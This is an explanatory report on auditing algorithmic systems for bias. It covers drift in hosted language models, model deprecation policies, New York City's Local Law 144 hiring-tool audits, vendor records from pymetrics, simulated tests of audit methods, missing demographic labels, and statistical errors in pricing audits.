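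Elite education is not a protected attribute, and investors may have good reasons to value it. Facchini chose it because the effect was large enough to follow over time, and does not claim that the effect is unfair. The gender results are closer to what a fairness audit would measure. Female founders got more money than male founders in all 16 runs, but d ranged from 0.07 to 0.54, so a company could not have assumed that the gap would be the same size in the next model.

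### Changed services and replaced models

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can become outdated. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by altering the safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. An auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell the two apart, so the cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown. In 2025, the audit's software also did not record the model name that the service reported.

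The distinction matters mainly because providers usually publish a date when they replace a model but may not announce changes to the service around it. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* rules out silent updates to the company's generally available models but allows them for experimental and preview versions.

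Even published dates may give an auditor little time. Facchini reviewed the policies and contracts of the five model providers and Together AI, the company that hosted DeepSeek's models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would remain available or unchanged. The stated notice periods were at most six months, and in the two cases where Facchini could compare them with practice, the provider gave only three:

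- Mistral announced the retirement of Mistral Large 2411 in February 2026 and carried it out in May.
- OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it did not give a reason in this case.

Google had no stated minimum for stable models. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, it announced that requests for that model would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that had audited 3.7 Flash in September could have kept requesting it by name without realising that this now gave it a different model.

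Providers can also shorten their notice periods. Anthropic currently promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. An earlier version of the page, with entries up to September 2024, promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed availability for at least a year after launch. Anthropic also acknowledges on the current page that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies.

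A company can still run a replay test before the shutdown if it gets three months' notice, but not if the host redirects its requests to the replacement model on the day of the announcement. Some hosts offer a workaround. Together AI, for example, lets customers run the original version of a replaced model on servers reserved for them.

### Re-audits triggered by changes

Facchini argues that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, whatever the date. Suppose an employer audits a hiring assistant in January and the provider replaces the underlying model in March. If the next audit is due the following January, the employer will rely for ten months on results from a model it no longer uses. Under Facchini's proposal, a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the version information attached to the model's answers would each require a new test. The employer would also use a fixed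 version of the model where possible.

Some of this is easy to automate. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that a customer's software can check. Unannounced changes are harder to detect. Claude Fable 5.1's effect, for example, changed while the reported model name stayed the same. A company could look for such changes by regularly repeating a fixed set of questions, but a small set would reveal only large changes. Facchini's 5,400 calls per run could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 in the elite effect, before allowing for the small number of names. With 540 calls, the change would have to be about 0.3.

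Facchini also proposes testing all of a provider's successive models for the same bias, because the elite advantage persisted as the provider replaced individual models. A company could use the results to decide what to look for in the next model, but not to predict how large the effect will be or which part of the decision it will affect. The evidence for the underlying theory is weaker than the number of calls suggests. Facchini developed most of the theory after seeing the first two rounds of results, so those rounds cannot independently confirm it. Only the prediction that the elite advantage would appear across different pitches came before the data that tested it.

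A rule based only on changes to the model would have missed the drift in the veterans' hospitals, because the original models never changed. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem with property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, where officials set a value for each home and normally keep it for three years. In the southern suburbs, the values set in 2017 were too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones. A home that sold for twice as much as another had an official value about 27% lower as a share of its price. Prices then rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, and this gap narrowed to about 23% before officials changed any values.

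Liu therefore recommends new audits when prices in different parts of the market start to diverge. A hospital or employer could likewise retest its system when the mix of patients or applicants changes by more than a set amount. Laws have mostly used other triggers. New York requires an annual audit of hiring tools, and the EU requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification of the system. Colorado's 2024 law required an assessment every year and another within 90 days of a substantial modification, but its 2026 replacement dropped both requirements.

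For a slow trend like that in the veterans' hospitals, a yearly audit is probably frequent enough, and testing more often would not solve the shortage of women with complications. Even a full year of operations would include at most about 150 deaths among women, giving a margin of error of about 6 points on a true positive rate of 80%. For a rented language model, a year is often too long, since three of Facchini's four models were no longer available by then. A year therefore works better as the maximum interval between audits, with earlier tests when the model or the people it is used to assess change.

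Tests without a user history would not detect interaction bias, however often an auditor repeated them. Both studies used such tests. The surgical models had no users, and each of Facchini's calls started with no memory of earlier ones.

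## Hiring tools: a vendor's records and the audits New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools. These audits normally use results from real applicants assessed while the tool was in use, so their figures can include interaction bias. Readers may or may not be able to recognise it, depending on what else the audits record.

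### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered if its output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion people reached. An employer may not use such a tool more than a year after its last audit. The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

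The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The rule's example has seven racial and ethnic categories, which gives

2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios.

Many tools produce scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group whose scores are above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

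The data must normally come from real use of the tool, by one employer or several. An employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, which the rule defines as any data other than records of real use. The auditor can leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and rate.

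The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit date, the data source, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit doesn't require a tool to meet a minimum impact ratio. One example in the rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish those results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might still be violating laws against discrimination.

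### A study of 116 audits

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no public collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated processing.

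The small number does not prove that the other companies broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. An employer may say, for example, that its recruiters give a tool's score no more weight than an applicant's experience. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law or has no covered tool. Wright and colleagues, in an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, called this "null compliance." Because employers have this discretion, the published audits are also probably not a representative sample of hiring tools.

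Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold. This sounds worse than Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, but the two results are compatible. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such ratio in an audit with 23 of them would be

1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 61%.

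Some low ratios also depend on very few people. In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The 53% is therefore weak evidence that half of the tools were biased. The pattern of the low ratios is more informative. They all came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had less than four-fifths of a White group's rate.

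Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. By definition, an impact ratio cannot be above 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that was. In one audit, the auditor appeared to have compared every group with the one that had the highest selection rate among those large enough to count, although a smaller group had a higher rate. The choice of comparison group can determine whether another group passes. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of the largest group and 42% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the small group and 0.84 when compared with the largest.

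About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of it was useless for detecting bias. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group about the same average, so the ratios are close to 1 in a large sample no matter how the tool treats people. Another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

Audits based on real records did not always make clear which employers the records came from. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues think probably came from the same underlying analyses. The rule allows employers to share an audit, but a job seeker reading one of these reports often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

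### When an applicant's group is unknown

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. The required ratios leave these people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could change the results. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another x applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate is between

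s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower figure is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper figure is the rate if it selected them. Dividing each by the highest group's rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 Black applicants, the highest group's selection rate was 0.45, and the group of 50 other applicants is unknown. The audit would report a ratio of 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. The range is from

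(40 / 150) / 0.45 = 0.59 to (90 / 150) / 0.45 = 1.33.

A figure above 1 means Black applicants would have the highest selection rate. The same published result could therefore come from a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths rule or from one that favours Black applicants. The lower end of the range was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could examine this way.

It is unlikely that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. Under a milder assumption, that they are divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure falls from 70% to 28%. In the example, if Black people make up a fifth of the applicants whose group is known, 10 of the 50 unknown applicants would be Black. The range would then be from

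(40 / 110) / 0.45 = 0.81 to (50 / 110) / 0.45 = 1.01,

and the tool would pass even in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that the milder assumption usually holds, based on research into how employers collect this information. For example, applicants who expect discrimination may be less willing to give their race.

An auditor can narrow the range without such an assumption by counting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 20 of the 50, the worst case is that the 30 rejected applicants are Black and the 20 selected ones are not, which would make the ratio (40 / 130) / 0.45, or 0.68. In the best case, the reverse is true, and the ratio would be (60 / 120) / 0.45, or 1.11. The law does not require auditors to publish this count, but the tool's records should contain it.

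All these ranges keep the highest group's rate at 0.45, so they are illustrations, not strict limits. If some of the selected applicants belonged to that group, its rate would rise and the ratio for Black applicants could be even lower.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Researchers rarely get the records behind such audits. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

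Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, planning ability and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers made the final decision, but each position received an average of 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues think applicants without a recommendation were very likely to be rejected.

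Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups was therefore

52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90,

which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the results and found no problem.

Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had given their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions.

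| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |

The 25.87% is a share of applications, including ones that the models recommended, so it does not mean that pymetrics wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applicants. A better measure of the harm is how many more recommendations Black applicants would have received if the models for those positions had recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group. This was 11,513, or about 7% of all applications by Black applicants. For Asian applicants, it was 29,320, or about 4%.

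The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions because the positions with adverse impact received more applications. They averaged almost 490 from Black applicants, compared with an average of at most about 200 across all the positions tested. The method may partly explain this, since a gap is more likely to be statistically significant in a position with many applicants.

Combining race with sex revealed more adverse impact. Only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women as a whole, but 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The comparison is slightly uneven because each group is measured against the group with the best rate, and that rate tends to be higher when more groups are compared. Even so, an auditor who tested only for sex would have found almost no adverse impact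 against women.

The results exclude the 59.83% of applicants whose race was missing. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact because they could not count affected people whose race was unknown and excluded positions with too few applicants of known race. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who withheld their race had different results. Gerchick and colleagues' widest range would be too wide to be useful here. There were about 17 applicants of unknown race for each known Black applicant, so the true recommendation rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from about 3% to 97%.

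The vendor, pymetrics, had tried to prevent these gaps by removing bias from every model before use. A study it funded found that the seven models examined had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. The gaps may have arisen because the people pymetrics used to balance a model differed from those who later applied for the job. If so, a model could have passed a test before release and then produced a gap among real applicants, even if it never learned from them. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

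The study covers only one vendor, and screening by games may work differently from screening by résumé. Adverse impact also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because an employer can defend a test that predicts job performance. The researchers had no independent measure of whether these models predicted it.

### How pooling hides a gap

Pooled results can look fair when gaps in different jobs cancel out. Suppose one vendor screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each for a finance job.

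| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, but the pooled ratio shows no disparity. A Black applicant for the finance job does not benefit from the higher selection rate for Black applicants at the warehouse. Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should measure each position separately, because American hiring guidelines were written for individual employers and call for results by job. They note that the city's sample audit seems to combine applicants from several employers.

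Pooling can also create a gap that no employer caused. Suppose the warehouse's recommendation rate is 80% for both groups and the finance firm's is 30% for both. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply to the finance firm, 80 of 100 White applicants apply to the warehouse, and the rest of each group apply to the other employer, the pooled rates are 40% and 70%. The ratio is 0.57, although each employer's rate is the same for both groups.

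The disadvantage of separating the results is that each position has fewer applicants. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants for a position. The rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio is 0.75. Across both groups, the model recommended 78 of 140 people, or 55.7%, and the standard test for a difference gives

z = 0.15 / √(0.557 × 0.443 × (1/100 + 1/40)) ≈ 1.6.

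This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the auditor could not rule out chance. If ten positions had the same results, the pooled figure would be about 5.1, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

An auditor can keep some of this precision by calculating the gap within each job and averaging the gaps. This avoids the false alarm in the second example, where both gaps are zero, but doesn't solve the problem in the first, where gaps of 20 points in opposite directions still average to zero. A vendor's audit should therefore give both the average and the results for each job large enough to test.

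Records from many employers can also reveal whether the same people are repeatedly turned away, which no single employer's audit could. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. The models assessed stored results from largely the same games, and 42 models served more than one employer. An applicant who scored badly with one company could therefore get the same score from the same model at another. This might happen even if each employer had an acceptable impact ratio.

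### Enforcement since 2023

When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which came out in December 2025.

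The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. Complaints would be a poor way to find bias even if every call got through. Applicants may notice that an employer has not published an audit, but they cannot see how often a tool selects other members of their group.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances in the same set. According to DLA Piper, department staff had not followed their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered compliance with the law's requirements, such as publishing the right information, so the 17 potential instances don't show that 17 tools were biased.

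The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement of the law, under which fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The firm conducts the bias audits the law requires, so it would gain from greater demand for them.

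By November 2026 the department had more capacity to act. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department had Sam Levine as its new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

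More enforcement would not by itself change what the audits measure. A July 2026 copy of the city's page for the rule, New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the version in force since 5 July 2023. A related law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study is separate from the yearly audits, though its findings could lead to changes.

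### Arguments over the law

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it produces public evidence about a process that usually leaves none. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits only because employers had to publish them, and could calculate the effect of missing data only because the rule requires a count of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The requirement to analyse race and sex in combination is also valuable, as the results for Black women at pymetrics show.

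Supporters of automated hiring add that human screening is often worse. One commenter on the city's proposed rule described recruiters who glance at a résumé for ten seconds and keep no record of why they rejected it. An auditor can at least count a tool's decisions. This is a good reason to audit tools, but it would also justify publishing selection rates for human recruiters, which the law does not require.

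Employers have objected to the cost and delay. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, told the city that the ten-day notice period would prolong staff shortages. This objection was to the notice, not the audit. Employers can give the notice in the job advert, so the delay may be small for those that already accept applications for at least two weeks.

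Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and does not require an employer to act on a bad result, so applicants may get no benefit from an accurate audit. Illinois law is more direct. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the state's human rights law that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

But a fixed threshold of 0.8 would work badly with the current audits. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants, regardless of group. About 17% of the time, a group of 17 people would by chance have a selection rate below 40%, which gives a ratio below 0.8 if the highest group's rate is 50%. With 23 ratios per audit, many fair tools would fail. A threshold would also give employers a stronger reason to choose data or methods that produce a passing result, a practice that Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking". Before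 setting a threshold, the law would need stricter rules on data, pooling and statistical significance.

A published audit can also give false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result green although the audit had used only test data. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. The law has probably informed researchers more than it has protected applicants so far.

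### What the audits could reveal about interaction bias

The requirement to use real records gives these audits one advantage over a test of a frozen model. If a hiring tool has learned from recruiters' choices or stored their remarks in its memory, the selection rates will reflect the effects. Audits that use test data don't have this advantage.

However, a low ratio does not show when the gap appeared. The summary must state when the employer began using the tool, which would at least show how long the tool has had to change. Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date in 86% of the audits. The rule does not require a version number, an earlier result for comparison or separate figures for each month.

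It also lets an auditor combine several years of data. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men every year while its selection rate for women falls.

| | Women selected that year | Impact ratio that year | Impact ratio over the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 47.5% | 0.95 | |
| Year 2 | 42.5% | 0.85 | |
| Year 3 | 37.5% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Year 4 | 32.5% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If the number of applicants is the same each year, an audit of the first three years gives a ratio of 0.85, although the tool failed the four-fifths rule in the third year. The next audit gives 0.75, although the ratio for the latest year is 0.65. The employer has met the yearly audit requirement throughout.

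Pooling employers' data causes a similar delay. Interaction bias can develop at one company because its recruiters use a tool differently from recruiters elsewhere. Suppose ten employers with equal numbers of male and female applicants share a tool that selects 50% of men at each company. It selects 47.5% of women at nine of the companies and 25% at the tenth. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.50 at the tenth company but 0.905 in the shared audit, which all ten can publish.

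Comparing one year's audit with the next could reveal a change, but Gerchick and colleagues found this difficult. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they could not have detected anything new. Employers and auditors also often posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier result unless somebody had saved it. Even where both reports survived and the ratios differed, the researchers could not tell whether the vendor had substantially changed the tool in between.

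A vendor's records are much better for this purpose. The pymetrics records included the date of each application and the model that scored it, so a researcher could follow one model's impact ratio from month to month. They might also reveal a feedback loop. Pymetrics trained its models on a client's current employees. If a client later replaced its model, the new model's training data could have included employees the old model had recommended, so the new model would have learned partly from the old one's choices. Bommasani and colleagues reported each position's results for the whole period and did not look for such a loop.

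Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a version number, the date of first use, the period the data cover and permanent access to earlier audits. Suppose an employer's ratio fell from 0.93 to 0.82 between two audits that covered separate years and the same version of a tool. With this information, a reader could rule out a new version as the cause, but not chance, a change in the applicants, a different cut-off or anything the tool had stored from its users. A replay test could distinguish between some of these causes, but Local Law 144 does not specify what access an auditor must have to the tool, so the auditor may be unable to run one.

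## Tests of the audits themselves

Gerchick and colleagues could find missing data and odd calculations in New York's audits, but they could not tell how many of the audits had reached the wrong conclusion, because they did not know which tools were fair. An auditor's false-alarm rate is the share of fair systems she flags, and her miss rate is the share of unfair systems she fails to flag. Audits of real systems can't reveal either rate, because nobody knows for certain which of those systems are fair. Researchers therefore build artificial settings, make the systems in them fair or unfair, and count how often an audit gets the right result.

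### Simulated cities

Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated thousands of cities, most with 800 residents. In each city, a system made a yes-or-no decision about every resident, such as whether to refuse a loan. A protected group lived mostly in certain areas. In some cities, refusals also clustered for harmless reasons, as they might if local job markets differed. In the unfair cities, the system refused people more often in areas where more of the protected group lived, even when their merits matched those of people elsewhere.

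The audit has six steps:

1. The regulator declares which facts make two people comparable.
2. The regulator declares how much a fair system's decisions may vary between areas.
3. The auditor maps where the protected group lives and removes the effect of location from people's recorded merits, without using the decisions.
4. The auditor measures the disparity between comparable people, along with its uncertainty.
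5. The auditor simulates fair decisions for the same residents many times and flags the system if its disparity exceeds about 95% of the simulated ones.
6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations behind it.

The disparity in step 4 is calculated from pairs of comparable people. A pair counts against the system if the system refused only the person in the area with more of the protected group. Pairs whose areas differ more get more weight.

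A fair system does not score zero on this measure. Suppose two comparable people live in areas where 40% and 20% of residents belong to the protected group, and a fair lender refuses each of them with a probability of 30%. On average, the pair adds

0.3 × 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.042.

If a weak job market legitimately raises the first person's probability to 35% and a strong one lowers the second's to 25%, the figure is 0.0525. If the job markets are swapped, it is 0.0325. A fair system's score therefore depends on where the weak job markets are.

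The declaration in step 2 had a large effect on the results. When the auditor assumed that only merit affects a fair system's decisions, she flagged 15.9% of fair cities with harmless clustering, about three times the intended 5%. Allowing for broad regional variation reduced this to 4.4%, and she detected 46.6% of unfair cities. Allowing for much finer variation reduced false alarms to 0.6%, but it also reduced detection to 11.0% because she now treated most of the unfairness as legitimate variation. The researchers gave the auditor everyone's true merits and the true geography of the protected group, so her results were better than a real auditor could expect.

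### Borrowed thresholds

A regulator might prefer to publish a single threshold for all cities. Jafta and colleagues tested this approach by setting a threshold that 5% of fair cities without harmless clustering would exceed, then applying it to cities with such clustering. The table compares this threshold with the ones from step 5, which are calculated separately for each city.

| What the auditor had | Threshold | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities missed |
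|---|---|---|---|
| True merits and geography | Borrowed | 21.0% | 31.6% |
| True merits and geography | City's own | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Estimates, as in a real audit | Borrowed | 9.2% | 72.6% |
| Estimates, as in a real audit | City's own | 3.4% | 77.6% |

The borrowed threshold caught more unfair cities, but only by flagging too many fair ones. Two simulated cities, chosen as illustrations, show that it can be wrong in both directions. The borrowed threshold of 0.0441 would have flagged a fair city that scored 0.0468, even though that score was below the city's own threshold of 0.0508. It would also have passed an unfair city that scored 0.0405, which was above that city's own threshold of 0.0396.

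Larger audits did not solve the problem. With the true merits and geography, the borrowed threshold flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 17.8% of those with 1,600. Having more residents makes the measurement of one city more precise without making its geography more like another city's. When the auditor wrongly assumed that only merit mattered, larger audits raised the false alarm rate from 11.0% to 21.4%.

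The miss rate of 77.6% matters most when an audit finds no unfairness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unfair. At the rates in the table's last row, the auditor would flag about 22 unfair systems and 31 fair ones. Of the 947 systems she did not flag, about 78 would be unfair, or 8%, which is only slightly below the 10% she started with. These rates apply to one size of city and one strength of unfairness, and an auditor would miss fewer unfair systems if the unfairness were more severe.

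### Hiding group labels on purpose

Researchers can also hide some of the information in real records to study missing group data, since the effect depends on why the data are missing. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women. If a random half of the women don't state their sex, the records will show about 20 of 50 selected, which is still 40%. The rate also stays about the same if women withhold their sex more often than men do, as long as withholding it doesn't depend on the tool's decision. But if 30 of the 60 rejected women withhold it and all the selected women state it, the records will show 40 of 70 selected, or 57%.

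Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran an automated audit on four prediction tasks, such as predicting income, using American census survey data. The audit compared five ways of building a model, including several intended to reduce bias, and recommended one by a fixed rule. Tomar then hid some of the race and sex labels from these methods, either at random or at rates that differed by group, and ran the audit again. When the rates differed by group, one majority group kept its labels four times as often as everyone else. The study did not test label loss linked to outcome.

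Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The seed also determined which records the audit used, so the second figure includes more sources of variation than the first. Even so, an auditor who reported only the 37.3% would probably blame missing labels for changes that often happen anyway.

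With no labels, the figure was 60.2%. Much of this was an artefact, because two of the methods then produced the same model as ordinary training, and the audit broke the tie alphabetically. Counting the identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar always used the full labels to measure the gaps and choose a method, which a real auditor could not do. The study therefore measured how missing labels affect the recommendation, but not the errors they cause in the measured gaps, so these results do not show that missing labels are harmless.

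One method sets a different cut-off for each group to equalise error rates. When it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it made results worse for combinations of race and sex in 94.2% of cases. Much of this was noise, since comparing two runs of the ordinary model with different random seeds gave 55.0%. But the method narrowed the gaps largely by making predictions worse for everyone. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex.

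Tomar proposes that an audit disclose nine things, which answer three questions:

- What did the auditor compare? The report should list every candidate method, the rule for choosing one, and any candidates that make identical predictions.
- How reliable is the comparison? It should state how often the result changes in a rerun with complete labels, what share of labels was available, and whether some groups were missing more labels than others.
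- Who bears the cost? It should give the gaps for combined groups, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is and how often it changes between reruns.

New York's rule already covers part of the list. The other items mostly require a rerun and better records, so they would add little work. Tomar has not tested whether regulators would find the list useful.

### Prices that contain no chance

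Some common tests can give the wrong answer even with complete data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examines the regressions that auditors use to check whether prices differ between groups after allowing for risk. The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that prices contain random noise. But a pricing program normally gives the same customer the same price every time, so the variation left unexplained by the regression comes from a part of the pricing rule that its simple equation cannot reproduce.

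Huang and Hooker used car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. The correct standard errors for the racial gap ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. Because the usual errors were sometimes too large and sometimes too small, an auditor could not correct them by allowing a wider margin. A plain comparison of two selection rates largely avoids this problem, because its margin of error comes from differences between the people in each group.

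The largest error was in a test for factors that act as proxies for race. The auditor estimates how strongly an area's risk affects prices, then repeats the estimate with the area's racial composition included. If the effect changes, risk was partly standing in for race. Let a and b be the two estimates. The variance of the change is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b).

The usual method leaves out the last term, as if the two estimates came from separate data. Because both come from the same prices, they rise and fall together, and the last term cancels nearly all of the rest. For one insurer, the effect changed by about 0.033. The usual standard error of 0.0245 gives a test statistic of 1.3, below the threshold of 1.645, while the corrected standard error of 0.0021 gives almost 16.

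None of the 34 insurers had a significant result with the usual method, but all of them did with the correction. Huang and Hooker flagged only the 16 for which the effect also changed by more than 10%, a cut-off they chose themselves. They did not flag an insurer with a change of 9.3%.

Huang and Hooker also object to treating a non-significant gap as a pass. Suppose a regulator tolerates gaps of up to 5 points. If a small audit finds a gap of 3 points, give or take 4, an ordinary significance test doesn't flag the system, even though the true gap could be 7. If a large audit finds a gap of 3 points, give or take 1, the same test flags the system, even though its gap is almost certainly within the tolerance. Huang and Hooker instead recommend equivalence testing, in which a system passes only if the whole range of plausible gaps is within the tolerance and fails only if the whole range is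 outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information".

All 34 insurers failed this kind of test, charging $34 to $158 more a year in mostly non-white areas than in white areas with similar recorded risk. To pass, an insurer had to meet both a 5% limit and a version of the four-fifths rule that allows prices up to 25% higher. The insurer with the smallest gap charged about 9% more, so it would have passed under the second limit alone. The data are limited because all the quotes were for one imaginary driver, and the insurance industry disputes the measure of risk.

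### Groups that overlap

Most of these calculations become harder when an auditor examines combinations of characteristics. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. They produce

6 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 2,520

combinations, so 10,000 applicants would provide about four people for each. If the auditor also includes broader groups, such as everyone of one race and religion regardless of the other characteristics, there are 4,703 groups, many of which overlap.

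*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. A gap of 12 points with a margin of error of 8 would count as 4, and the same gap with a margin of 15 would count as zero. This prevents many false alarms in small groups, but a group with four members will nearly always score zero, no matter how badly the system treats it.

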